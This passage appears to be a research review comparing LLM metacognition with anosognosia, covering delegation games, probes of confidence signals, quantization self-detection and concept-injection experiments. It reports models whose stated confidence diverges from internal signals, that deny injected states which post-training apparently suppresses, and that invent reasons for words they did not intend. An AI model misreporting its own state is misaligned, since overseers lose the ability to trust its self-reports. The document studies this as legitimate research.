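Animals cannot say how sure they are, so psychologists let them skip difficult trials and see which ones they skip. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, adapted this method for 17 models. In the Delegate Game, a model sees how a fictitious teammate did on 50 questions. It then gets another set of questions and tries to maximize the team's score by either answering each one or passing it to the teammate. Ackerman had already tested the model on those questions, and so knew which ones it would probably get wrong.

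Some questions are hard for everyone, so Ackerman controlled for topic, question length, human difficulty ratings and, where possible, the model's own guess at how many college-educated people would know the answer. The remaining correlation between whether a model had earlier answered a question correctly and whether it chose to answer it was 0.3 at most, and for many models it was close to zero on some sets of questions. When Ackerman used the spread of the model's token probabilities instead of its correctness, the correlations were as high as nearly 0.5. Newer models generally did better.

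The models often relied on misleading cues. For example, several delegated questions with numerical answers more often, even though they were better than average at those. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 raised the team's score above what the better of the two players would have scored alone. It did so on two of the four question sets, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points.

Ackerman also asked the models whose token probabilities were available how confident they were of getting each question right. In most cases, their decisions in the game followed the token probabilities more closely than these ratings did, and the ratings depended more on surface cues. Of these experiments, this result comes closest to the patients' pattern, because the models' behavior reflects an internal signal better than their reports do. But token probabilities are an imperfect guide to correctness, and Ackerman did not test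 whether the decisions separated right answers from wrong ones better than the ratings did.

The result also depends on the game. In a simpler version without a teammate, models could pass on a question or answer it, gaining a point if right and losing one if wrong. Their choices there depended more on how hard the question was for people in general. The contract experiment has the same payoffs, so Sonnet may have declined contracts that looked hard for anyone rather than those it in particular would fail.

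A second game tests whether a model can tell what it would answer. Ackerman told the model that its earlier answer to a question was wrong, without showing it that answer, and asked for a different one. To succeed, the model had to avoid an answer it couldn't see. In a comparison version, Ackerman said only that the answer had been lost. Many models changed their answers more often when told they were wrong than when told the answer was lost, but only three OpenAI models did so on both sets of multiple-choice questions in a way that guessing, picking implausible options or adding randomness could not explain. The best results were about half of what perfect self-knowledge would produce.

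In a conference presentation of the work, Ackerman (2026) added that training may have taught the models facts about what they know. A model that has learned it is bad at dates can delegate a question about a date without detecting any uncertainty about that particular question.

### Which conditions the experiments meet

The table compares four of these designs with the five conditions for a convincing dissociation.

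| Design | Independent measure of failure | Report denies the failure | Decision varies with the failure | Both concern the same task | Simpler explanations excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts (Barkan and colleagues) | Yes | Partly: estimates too high on average | Somewhat | Yes, in one reply | No: risk aversion, instructions |
| Commit or abstain (Kumaran) | Yes | Not shown for particular questions | Weakly | Yes, the same answer | Partly |
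| Steering and thresholds (Kumaran and colleagues) | Yes | Not tested | Weakly | Yes, the same questions | Partly |
| Delegate Game (Ackerman) | Yes | Not tested | Weakly, and not in all models | Yes, the same questions | Partly: surface cues controlled |

All four have an answer key or automatic tests, so an independent measure of failure is the easiest condition to meet, and denial is the hardest. If a model states 80% confidence in an answer that turns out to be wrong, that is not a denial in the clinical sense, because even a well-calibrated model would be wrong on a fifth of the questions it answers with that confidence.

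None of these studies ran the experiment that would be a closer match. It would need tasks that a model fails on nearly every attempt but repeatedly predicts it can do, like the web-server task that Qwen3.5-9B never solved. Researchers could mix these with tasks that the model rates just as highly and does solve, and let it decline any task for a penalty. If it declined mostly the tasks it fails, its choices would reflect knowledge that was missing from its forecasts, and neither risk aversion nor a general discount on its own estimates could explain the difference.

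## Do internal signals contradict stated confidence?

A model's decisions reveal only a little more about its failures than its stated confidence does, but researchers can also look inside the model. If its internal signals separate the questions it will get wrong from the ones it will get right, and its stated confidence doesn't, the model may resemble the patient who denies his paralysis but grips the tray near the middle.

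### Three measures on the same questions

Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, compared three signals from Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, on 1,000 trivia questions. The model answered each question and stated its confidence as a percentage. Cacioli also computed how widely the model spread its probability over possible first tokens, a form of token-probability confidence, and recorded activations for a probe. Cacioli used an answer key to compute an AUROC for each signal.

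The model got 57% of the questions right but stated near-maximum confidence 98% of the time, so its stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.55. The token measure reached 0.70, and the probe reached 0.62 to 0.84, depending on the layer and token.

The comparison somewhat favors the probe, because it learns from hundreds or thousands of answers marked right or wrong, while the model gets no such help before it states a percentage. This matters most for calibration, since a probe fitted to a model that is right 57% of the time will give estimates that average about 57%, even if it can't tell right answers from wrong ones.

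### How to train and check a probe

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used one of the simplest kinds of probe. They recorded the activations at each question's last token and averaged them over the questions the model went on to get right (μ₁) and, separately, over the ones it got wrong (μ₀). The difference w = μ₁ − μ₀ is a direction in the space of possible activations. A new question with activations h gets the score

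(h − m) · w / |w|,

where m is the midpoint between the two averages.

Suppose each recording held only two numbers, and the averages were (4, 3) for right answers and (1, −1) for wrong ones. Then w is (3, 4), its length is 5, and m is (2.5, 1). A new question with activations (4, 2) scores (1.5 × 3 + 1 × 4)/5 = 1.7. The score is positive, so the probe predicts a right answer.

Real recordings hold thousands of numbers, so a probe can easily fit chance patterns in its training questions. Researchers therefore test it on questions left out of training. If they have several attempts at one question, they must put them all in either the training set or the test set, or the probe can succeed by recognizing a question from training. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) groups its data by task for this reason and chooses the probe's settings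 without using the test tasks.

Another check is to shuffle the labels "right" and "wrong" at random and train the probe again. It should do no better than guessing on held-out questions. If it does better, information is leaking. There was such a leak in an early version of the software behind *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026). The recording continued after the model had started to answer, so the probe's input included part of the output it was supposed to predict.

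For self-knowledge, the most important control is a predictor trained on the same labels as the probe but given only the text of the question. If it does as well as the probe, the probe may be detecting only the type of question.

### A signal before the answer

A patient who says he can lift his arm is making a claim before trying. The closest equivalent in a model is a signal present before it starts to answer. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues looked for such a signal in six open models. They trained a probe on trivia questions and tested it on other trivia and on new subjects. Their text-only predictor used a numerical summary of each question's meaning from a separate model. The table gives AUROCs for two of the six models.

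| Model | Signal | Trivia | Which country a city is in | Simple arithmetic | Math word problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Stated confidence | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| | Question text | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| | Probe | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| Mistral 7B | Stated confidence | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| | Question text | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| | Probe | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.58 |

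On trivia, the text-only predictor beat the probe for five of the six models, but what it learned there was much less useful on new subjects. Excluding word problems, the probe was the best of the three signals in 22 of 24 comparisons on new subjects. In one of the two exceptions, Llama 3.3 70B's stated confidence beat the probe on simple arithmetic, so stated confidence sometimes contains more information than a probe can find.

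None of the signals predicted success on word problems well. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that recalling facts and doing arithmetic may depend on different internal mechanisms. It may also be impossible to tell in advance whether a multi-step calculation will go wrong.

Some models occasionally wrote "I don't know", although the researchers had pressed them for an answer in the prompt. These questions had some of the lowest probe scores, so at least part of the signal seems to reach the output. However, the researchers had counted these replies as wrong answers when they trained the probe, so it was partly trained to give them low scores.

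When the questions asked for people's birth years, Mistral's correct answers with the highest probe scores were about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. Its answer about A. A. Milne also scored high but was wrong by ten years. These cases suggest that the probe may have been tracking how famous a person is, since fame alone would produce much the same pattern.

### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

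Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, compared a probe for accuracy with a probe for stated confidence in small open models from three families. They trained the accuracy probe on activations from prompts that asked the model only to solve a problem. It learned to predict how often the model would be right in 50 attempts, and in Qwen2.5-7B its predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with the actual success rate. They trained the confidence probe on prompts that asked only how confident the model was that it could solve the problem, and it learned to predict the number the model would state. A third kind of prompt asked for both a solution and a confidence level.

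The two probes pointed nearly at right angles to each other. The cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle, stayed below 0.04 at every layer of Qwen2.5-7B, so the angle was about 88 degrees or more. Moving the activations along the accuracy direction would therefore hardly change the stated-confidence probe's reading.

In a space with thousands of dimensions, two directions picked at random are almost always close to orthogonal, so any two unrelated probes would show a low cosine. Accuracy and stated confidence could also overlap in directions that neither probe used. To check this, Miao and Ungar found ten directions for each quantity and removed them from the activations. Stated confidence was still 96 to 99% as predictable as before without the accuracy directions, and accuracy was still 72 to 96% as predictable without the stated-confidence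 directions.

Miao and Ungar conclude that the models' miscalibration is "a readout failure, not a knowledge deficit". The geometry alone doesn't show this. If the numbers a model states have little to do with its success rate, probes for the two will have little in common, whatever caused the mismatch. The miscalibration is a readout failure only if the model could have used the information about accuracy in its report.

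The angle also depended on the prompt. When both directions were computed from the prompt that asked only for confidence, the cosine between them reached 0.26. With the combined prompt it fell as low as −0.63, so the direction of higher stated confidence pointed partly toward lower accuracy. Miao and Ungar attribute this reversal to interference from reasoning. But they read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model began to reason, so the wording of the prompt may be the cause.

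### Small models and damaged photographs

One of the widest reported gaps between stated confidence and token probabilities is in vision-language models, which take images as well as text. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) tested two small models on 100 photographs of food and asked them to pick each dish's name from four options. The models saw the photographs clean and with six kinds of damage, including blur, compression and darkness, at three levels each.

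The stated confidence of one model, Qwen2-VL, averaged between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 conditions. In most of them, its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as guessing, while its token probabilities had an AUROC above 0.9. The other model, SmolVLM, gave a usable confidence figure in only one of five trial attempts, so there was almost no stated confidence to compare with its token probabilities.

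Many of these AUROCs depend on very few mistakes. Qwen2-VL got 99 of the 100 clean photographs right, so its AUROC of 0.92 depends on how one wrong answer ranked. Ferdous lists four conditions in which the difference between the two signals is statistically robust, but in at least three of them the model made only one mistake. The strong glare condition provides better evidence, with 13 mistakes and AUROCs of 0.91 for token probabilities and 0.69 for stated confidence.

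The darkest photographs produced by far the most mistakes. Qwen2-VL got only 22% right, slightly worse than guessing, yet its stated confidence fell by only 0.03 and its token-probability confidence by 0.06. The AUROC was 0.68 for stated confidence and 0.62 for token probabilities, so token probabilities had no advantage in the condition with the most data. There is no sign of a readout failure, because neither signal fell much.

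### Where the three-way comparison breaks down

Ghosh and colleagues planned a stricter comparison and fixed their main hypotheses in advance. They tested five Qwen2.5 models on three sets of factual questions and three sets of math problems, for 30 combinations of model and question set. They measured stated confidence, trained a probe, and used the agreement among ten sampled answers to each question in place of token probabilities. The comparison had several problems.

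The models' stated confidence depended on the response format. They gave a number from 0 to 100, picked one of five labels such as "fairly confident", or chose between answering and passing. The correlations between these formats ranged from −0.07 to 0.25. More than 13,000 of the 15,000 numbers were 90 or higher, but the models passed on 27% of those same questions. A right answer earned one point and a wrong one lost two, so for a model that was really 90% sure, the expected gain from answering was 0.7 points.

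The probe was trained to predict whether a model's ten answers to a question would vary more than usual, not whether they were correct. A model can give the same wrong answer ten times. In that case, the probe could correctly predict high consistency while the model's low stated confidence was also justified. The two measures therefore fail the condition that both concern the same deficit.

The probe also did not consistently beat the question-only control, a simple predictor that used only the words in the question. For factual questions, the signal usually appeared in the first few layers, where the control did at least as well as the probe in nine of 11 combinations. At its best layer, the probe beat the control in all 11, but choosing the best of 21 depths after the fact favors the probe.

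Only 842 test questions, from ten of the 30 combinations, had all three signals. On these questions, stated confidence had the lowest calibration error, 0.037 against 0.050 for the probe and 0.070 for agreement. But it had the worst Brier score, 0.171 against 0.152 for the probe and 0.147 for agreement. After rescaling, stated confidence stayed close to the average success rate, so it was well calibrated but did not distinguish well between questions answered correctly and incorrectly.

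How closely the probe and stated confidence agreed depended on whether the signals were calibrated. Across all the test questions with both signals, their raw values correlated at only 0.09. After Ghosh and colleagues calibrated each signal within each combination, the correlation was 0.83, mostly because some combinations were much harder than others.

### Is the probe only reading difficulty?

Probes, like forecasts, may predict success only by detecting that a question is hard for every model. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) points out that most studies that predict success from activations do not control for difficulty. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe of a model's activations 48 tokens into its reasoning predicted whether the eventual answer would be right, with an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.52 for surface features of the text.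 But on a second set of questions, designed to test for difficulty, features of the question predicted success about as well as the activations did. Some signal remained when the study compared two answers to the same question.

Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, found a similar split in models that reason before they answer. Their probe read the activations between the reasoning and the answer. On one set of factual questions, the calibration error was 0.53 for Qwen3-14B's stated confidence and 0.01 for the probe, which they had trained on a different set. But when they compared only answers to the same question, the probe's AUROC was about 0.65, so it mainly detected which questions the model could answer. That could be self-knowledge, but only to the extent that this model knows different things from other models.

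*Knowing Without Naming* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared models' stated confidence with probes of their internal signals. Six models read definitions and tried to name the words. Before trying, they rated how confident they were that they could pick the word out of four options. These ratings predicted failure no better than chance, and a probe did better. But the other five models' average failure rate on the same word predicted failure better than any of the probes.

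In the same experiment, a model failed to use knowledge it had. Qwen2.5-72B read a definition of "unilateralism" and answered "isolationism" 21 times out of 21. It could still pick the right word from four options, and when Xia and colleagues told it that the word began with "u", it got the word 20 times out of 20. The model knew the word but didn't recognize its own failure. When models could report that a word was on the tip of their tongue, they did so about as often for words they could not recognize as for words they could.

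*Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (Kim and Moon, 2026) provides the best evidence that a signal can be specific to one model. Kim and Moon tested 26 open models on 11 kinds of visual task. For each kind of task, they calculated how much better or worse each model did than the other models' results would suggest. They did the same for each model's confidence and correlated the two sets of differences. A signal that followed only shared difficulty would give a correlation of zero.

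With just five questions of each kind, the probability a model gave its own answers scored 0.26 on average. Other models' answer probabilities scored −0.01, so the signal was not a property of the questions. The models' reports contained less of this signal, with confidence stated right after answering scoring 0.13 and forecasts made in advance scoring 0.12. The gap was much wider for GPT-6 Luna, whose answer probabilities scored 0.78 over all the questions and whose forecasts scored −0.03.

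This is a real difference between what a model computes and what it reports, but it appeared only once the models began to answer. When Kim and Moon trained probes on activations from before the attempt in three models, they found no signal specific to the model, though they had few kinds of task to train on. For facts, Ashuach and colleagues did find a small advantage for a model's own activations before the model answered.

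### Decoding a deficit and knowing about it

Even a signal specific to one model may not reflect anything the model knows. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) traces linear probes back to methods for decoding brain scans and takes them to show that a model is "determining the truth of a statement" partway through its layers. This inference needs care, because a radiologist can predict from a stroke patient's brain scan that his left arm is paralyzed, yet the patient may have no idea that it is. The grip on the tray is better evidence of knowledge because the information guides the patient's hand.

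Activations that mark a name as obscure will predict a model's wrong answers about that person. This doesn't mean the model contains anything like the judgment "I will get this wrong", or that such a judgment would change what it does.

A causal intervention such as activation steering, which changes the activations but not the question, can show whether the network uses the signal. The most useful result for the comparison with anosognosia would be if steering along the accuracy direction made the model decline more questions without changing its accuracy or stated confidence. The model would then be using information about failure that its stated confidence did not reflect.

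The existing interventions fall short of this. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) describes a probe for difficulty. Steering changed the probe's reading but not how long the model reasoned, though a model that used an estimate of difficulty might be expected to reason longer on harder problems. Stronger steering might have changed how long it reasoned.

Miao and Ungar steered Mistral-7B along the stated-confidence direction. On math problems this moved its average stated confidence from 65% down to 23% or up to 99%, so the direction does affect the report. But they found the direction using prompts that included instructions such as telling the model to assume it was probably wrong, so it may partly represent obedience to the prompt. They never steered along the accuracy direction, and only read it to decide how far to shift the stated confidence on each question. This cut Mistral's calibration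 error from 35 points to 3, but their procedure carried the information from the probe to the report, and the model may have no such connection of its own.

Kumaran and colleagues changed how often Gemma 3 abstained by steering it, which is closer to the patient's grip because abstaining is a decision. But the signal behind such decisions may be only weakly related to whether the answer is correct. In Gemma 4, Kumaran and colleagues trained probes on activations from just after the model had answered, before it was told that it could abstain. The probes predicted whether the model would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, but whether its answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66.

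## Can a model detect a change in its own computation?

Neurologists can't choose where a stroke damages the brain, and they rarely have a record of what the patient could do beforehand. Animal researchers avoid both problems by damaging a known part of the brain and comparing each animal's abilities before and after. Language models allow an even cleaner comparison, because an experimenter can alter a model's weights or activations, keep an unaltered copy, give both the same input, and check their self-reports against what was changed.

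The altered model is worse off than the patient in one respect, because it has no memory of running before the alteration, while the patient remembers lifting his arm last week. Unless its weights encode some expectation of what its activations should look like, it has nothing to compare its present state with.

### Rounding a model's weights

Izawa and colleagues altered their models by quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Developers routinely do this to save memory. A model with 32 billion weights takes up 64 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 16 gigabytes at 4 bits.

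Four bits can represent 16 values, such as the whole numbers from −8 to 7. A group of four weights might be 0.70, 0.26, −0.12 and −0.43. Dividing them by 0.1 gives 7, 2.6, −1.2 and −4.3, which round to 7, 3, −1 and −4. The model multiplies these by 0.1 when it needs them, so it now works with 0.7, 0.3, −0.1 and −0.4. If the inputs to the four weights are 1, 2, 1 and 1, their weighted sum changes from 0.67 to 0.80. Eight bits can represent 256 values, so the steps are about 18 times finer and the sum is 0.667.

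Izawa and colleagues used three methods. Round-to-nearest works as in the example, with a separate scale for each group of 128 weights. GPTQ and AWQ also use a sample of ordinary text to find a rounding that does less damage.

### How much ability the models lost

If rounding changes a model's weights but not its performance, the model has no deficit, so a report that nothing is wrong isn't a denial. The table gives scores on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, for the four open models in the study. The last four columns give the percentage-point change from the 16-bit score.

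| Model | 16-bit score | 8-bit GPTQ | 4-bit GPTQ | 4-bit AWQ | 4-bit round-to-nearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 61.6 | +0.1 | −0.3 | −0.5 | −2.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.0 | +0.1 | −4.3 | −4.1 | −6.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 65.2 | −0.2 | −2.8 | −25.5 | −4.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 69.1 | −0.1 | −1.3 | −2.5 | −43.3 |

The 8-bit GPTQ models lost almost nothing, and the 4-bit ones lost at most 4.3 points. Only two combinations of model and method appear to cause serious damage. Gemma does badly with AWQ, losing 18.8 points even at 8 bits. Qwen3-32B lost 43 points with 4-bit round-to-nearest, but only 3.9 points on a second benchmark of reasoning tasks. The rounding may have disrupted something the exam questions in particular required, perhaps the answer format.

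### Asking a quantized model about itself

The researchers asked each model whether it had undergone any internal modification, whether its weights were quantized, and whether they were 16-bit, 8-bit or 4-bit. They asked each question in 240 forms, varying the wording and the order of the options, and the models answered each form three times without reasoning first. A model that always answers "quantized" will be right about every quantized version of itself, so the test is whether its answers change when its weights do.

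The models' answers did not change meaningfully between 16 and 8 bits. At 4 bits, Qwen3-8B reported quantization more often, but Llama and Qwen3-32B answered much as before, and the results varied widely between quantization methods. Izawa and colleagues attribute the shifts to severe loss of performance, not to awareness of it. The benchmark scores don't fit that explanation well, because Qwen3-8B lost the least ability of the four models, while Qwen3-32B had the largest single loss.

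Some patients recognize their paralysis when they watch themselves on video. The researchers tried an equivalent by showing each model a benchmark question and its own answer before asking about its state. This made no consistent difference. But a video shows an arm that isn't moving, whereas a 4-bit model's answer usually looks much like a 16-bit model's.

Izawa and colleagues also asked about the cause of a deficit instead of the deficit itself. A stroke patient who accepts that his arm is paralyzed can't tell by introspection which artery is blocked, and a model asked for its bit-width is in a similar position. The equivalent of "Can you lift your arm?" would be to ask the damaged Qwen3-32B whether it could still answer the exam questions and compare its forecast with the one it gave at 16 bits. The study didn't include this test, so it showed that the models failed to identify an alteration,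 but not that they denied a lost ability.

### A trace in the activations

The alteration might have left no trace inside the models, which would explain why their answers were uninformative. To check, Izawa and colleagues ran the same 3,000 prompts through the 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit GPTQ versions of each model and trained a probe to tell the versions apart. Before the first quantized layer, the probe was right 33% of the time, which is chance. Immediately after that layer, it was right nearly 100% of the time, and its accuracy stayed above 80% through the rest of the network.

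The models' responses contained almost no trace of which version had written them. When the researchers fed responses from all three versions into the unaltered model and trained a probe on its activations, the probe identified the correct version just under 40% of the time. With Gemma, the probe recognized 48% of the 4-bit responses but only 30% of the 8-bit ones.

The probe's accuracy in the first result doesn't show that the model knows about the alteration. Different weights are bound to produce different activations from the same prompt, just as the weighted sum in the example moved from 0.67 to 0.80. The probe also learned from labeled samples of all three versions, whereas each model runs as only one of them.

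### Training a model to name its precision

Izawa and colleagues then tried to teach the models to detect quantization, first from text, by training each 16-bit model on 42,000 examples. Shown a single response, the trained models identified the precision of the model that wrote it only 35 to 39% of the time. Shown one response from each version side by side, they matched a response to a given precision about 62% of the time and picked out the 4-bit one in more than 85% of cases. So the models could detect the difference mainly by comparison. Even then, an unaltered model was judging the output of altered ones, which is closer to recognizing a deficit in another model than to being aware of one's own.

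Training on internal states worked much better. The researchers added the same LoRA adapter, a small set of extra trainable weights, to the 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions of a model. All three versions received identical text, including earlier answers that always came from the 16-bit version, and the adapter learned to make each one name its own precision. Accuracy passed 90% within 600 training steps and reached 100% on the question templates, including 20 left out of training. When the researchers repeated the training with three identical 16-bit copies as a control, accuracy never rose above chance, so the adapter must have used differences in the computation and not cues in the text.

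The trained models could name their bit-width correctly but couldn't apply the label. When asked whether they were modified or quantized, they answered yes more often at 8 and 4 bits, but also at 16 bits, where the correct answer was no. Understanding that weights are 4-bit includes knowing that they are quantized, so naming the bit-width isn't enough to show that a model is aware of its state.

The skill also failed on unfamiliar forms of quantization. An adapter trained on GPTQ labeled 8-bit models "16-bit" when they had been quantized with AWQ or round-to-nearest. Its accuracy dropped steeply even when the researchers kept GPTQ and changed only the number of weights sharing a scale, from 128 to 64 or 256. Training on both GPTQ and AWQ did not solve the problem. The adapter had learned to match particular traces to particular labels, much as a patient might learn to answer "It's paralyzed"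 to one doctor's question without being able to say whether he can clap.

*Do You Feel Dizzy?* (2026) describes a model trained to report which of nine number formats it is running in. Adding more formats makes the skill more useful, but recognizing known formats is still different from noticing that something has changed. Izawa and colleagues suggest having a model memorize its normal internal state and report departures from it. This would be more like awareness of a deficit, since it could work for kinds of damage the model had never encountered.

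### Reporting the temperature

The sampling routine applies temperature, a randomness setting, after the network has computed its probabilities. Temperature therefore affects the text but, unlike quantization, doesn't change the computation behind the next token. This would explain why models seem to judge their temperature from what they wrote.

The original example of a model correctly judging its own temperature comes from Comsa and Shanahan's *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025). They count this as introspection in a "lightweight" sense, which requires only that a report be accurate and caused by the state it describes.

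Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this definition is too broad. If someone takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes, he can report his fever accurately, and the fever caused the report, but he has not introspected. They propose that introspection must be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

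They ran the experiment with "crazy" sentences on four GPT and Gemini models at 21 temperatures from 0 to 2. They also found the reverse effect, with models nearly always reporting a low temperature after a factual sentence. When every model judged sentences written at clearly low or clearly high temperatures, the models did no better than guessing, even on sentences they had written themselves.

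Izawa's trained models might pass the test that Song and colleagues propose, because an outsider who sees only the text does much worse. But those models couldn't detect whether they were quantized, so privileged access to a state doesn't guarantee any understanding of it.

### Injected concepts

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether models could detect changes to their own activations. To obtain a vector for the concept of bread, he recorded a model's activations on the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for similar prompts about other words. He then told the model that he might inject "thoughts" into its network, added the vector to its activations, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about.

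A response counted as a success if it was coherent, reported an injection before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept. The order matters because a model that had already written about the concept could infer from its own text that something was wrong. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the models in public use reported one.

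Models did not report most injections, and some denials mentioned the injected concept. After an injection of "ocean", one model answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." This resembles a patient who denies his paralysis while his hand adjusts for it. But steering a model toward a concept makes it likely to mention that concept whether or not any part of the model detected the injection, so the mention isn't evidence of detection.

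Detection also depended heavily on the explanation the model received beforehand. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injection raised the rate of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but only two of 50 responses suggested that the model had recognized the concept.

In another experiment, Lindsey put an irrelevant word such as "bread" into a model's reply and asked whether it had meant to say that. Models usually said the word was an accident. When Lindsey also injected the same concept into the activations before the word appeared, Opus 4.1 called the word an accident less often and sometimes invented a reason for having said it. Injecting a different concept had a weaker effect. The model therefore seems to use its earlier activations when judging what it intended, and a false signal in them can produce a false claim.

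### Does injection just make models say yes?

An injection might push a model toward "yes" whatever the question. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater?" The injection raised the probability of "yes" on these questions as much as on the question about injected thoughts, so a general bias toward "yes" explained the whole effect.

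That result may apply only to small models. Lindsey ran a similar control on Opus 4.1 and found no increase in yes answers to unrelated questions. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), which Lindsey co-wrote, adds evidence from Gemma 3 27B. For 23% of pairs of concepts that the model usually detected, steering along the difference between the two concepts triggered detection in both directions. A single direction that promoted "yes" would not explain this, because steering in the opposite direction should promote "no".

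A bias can also be specific to this kind of question. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. In many layers, injection made Qwen report that a different model had received an injection about as often as it reported one in itself. Even in a layer where that bias was small, Qwen claimed in 29% of trials to feel as though it had hands, and agreed in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. In that layer, it reported its own injections more often than it made any of these other claims, so bias probably explains some but not all of the detections.

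### Altered activations or a strange prompt?

Singh and colleagues accept that injection tests require privileged access, since nothing in the prompt reveals whether an injection occurred. But Singh and colleagues also require representations of other representations, which they call second-order computation. An example would be a representation that the thought of bread is out of place, as opposed to a first-order representation of bread.

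Accurate reports can't show which kind a model has. Suppose a program prints "My activations were altered" whenever the size of an activation vector exceeds some limit. It could detect injections reliably without representing its own state as altered. Using internal states to produce a report doesn't show that a model has such a representation either, because a model uses internal states in everything it does, including judging whether a film review is positive.

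Lindsey's experiment has only normal trials and injected ones, so "my activations were altered" and "something is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials. Singh and colleagues separated the two claims by adding trials without injection in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept.

When the only options were an injection or no injection, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B detected real injections with few false alarms on normal trials, as Claude had. But they also frequently reported injections on the trials with the obsessive prompt. When Singh and colleagues added the option of reporting a manipulated prompt, Llama performed near chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen mostly chose "no intervention".

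The mistakes in the two-option test are partly excusable, because an instruction to be obsessed with volcanoes also changes a model's activations, and the model had no correct way to report a strange prompt. The mistakes in the three-way test are harder to excuse, because the model could read the instruction in the text. Singh and colleagues conclude that the reports could reflect a general sensitivity to anything irregular. They don't conclude that the models lack introspection, and they point out that a system that really monitors itself might recognize an unusual state without knowing its source.

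Some of Lindsey's results suggest that Claude does better at this. In one experiment, Lindsey gave the model a sentence, injected an unrelated concept into its activations, and asked it either to copy out the sentence or to name the word it was "thinking" about. At intermediate injection strengths, Opus 4.1 could do both, so the injected concept did not simply become part of what it read. But the prompt told the model which one to report. Singh and colleagues couldn't run their test on Claude, since only Anthropic can alter its activations.

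An alarm that responds to any irregularity would still be useful for an analogy with deficits. A patient who says "Something is wrong with me" after a stroke has partial awareness, even if he doesn't know the problem is his arm.

### Detection without content

Lederman and Mahowald's results suggest that models are in about that position. They injected 821 concepts and counted only coherent answers. Depending on the layer, Qwen detected 4 to 54% of the injections but named the right concept in only 1 to 14% of trials. Neither Qwen nor Llama reported an injection in the 80 control trials.

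When Qwen named a wrong concept, it answered "apple" 75% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21%. The models' wrong guesses were ordinary, concrete and pleasant things, whereas partial access to the content should tend to produce wrong guesses that resemble the right answer, such as "sea" for "ocean".

Further experiments separated detecting an injection from naming it. When the researchers stopped steering at the end of the prompt, Qwen detected injections about as often as before but named the right concept much less often, especially when the injection was in the middle or later layers. Correct guesses came later in the answer than wrong ones. For injections in one layer, correct guesses appeared after about 43 words on average, while the wrong guess "apple" appeared after about 12. This suggests that the model names the right concept mainly because steering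 eventually pushes that concept into the text.

Lederman and Mahowald still conclude that these models can introspect, and compare the models to people who know something has happened in their minds and then make up an account of what it was. This reading is reasonable for detection, but it limits how far we can trust a model's description of its internal state. Lindsey himself warns that the details in Claude's descriptions may be invented.

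### A circuit that denies by default

The strongest reply to the critics comes from tracing how detection works. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* identifies "gate" features in Gemma 3 27B that promote the answer "No" and are most active when no concept is injected. An injected concept activates many weaker features in earlier layers, which suppress the gates and allow the model to answer "Yes".

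The researchers tested this by changing the gates directly. In trials with an injection, resetting the gates to their normal values cut the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%. In trials without one, copying in the gate values from injected trials made the model report injections up to 25% of the time. So the gates help cause the model's reports, which aren't guesses from the wording of the prompt.

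The circuit doesn't show whether the computation is second-order. Features that switch off a default "No" when activations are unusual could be a more elaborate version of the program that checks one number against a limit. Singh and colleagues describe this research as a first step toward the evidence they want.

Post-training seems to both create the ability to detect injections and hide it. Before post-training, Gemma reported injections in about 40% of trials, whether or not the researchers had injected anything. Another model, OLMo, could tell injected trials from normal ones only after a stage of training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. When the researchers removed the direction in Gemma's activations that controls refusals, detection at a low injection strength rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose only from 0% to 7.3%. They suggest that training a model to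 deny having thoughts also makes it deny injections it could have detected.

Lederman and Mahowald found the same conflict between layers. In trials where Qwen and Llama denied an injection, they estimated which answer each model would have given if it had stopped at an earlier layer. In the middle layers, the ratio of "yes" to "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, but it fell again before the answer. On ordinary questions whose answer was no, injection lowered this ratio, so a general push toward "yes" doesn't explain the rise.

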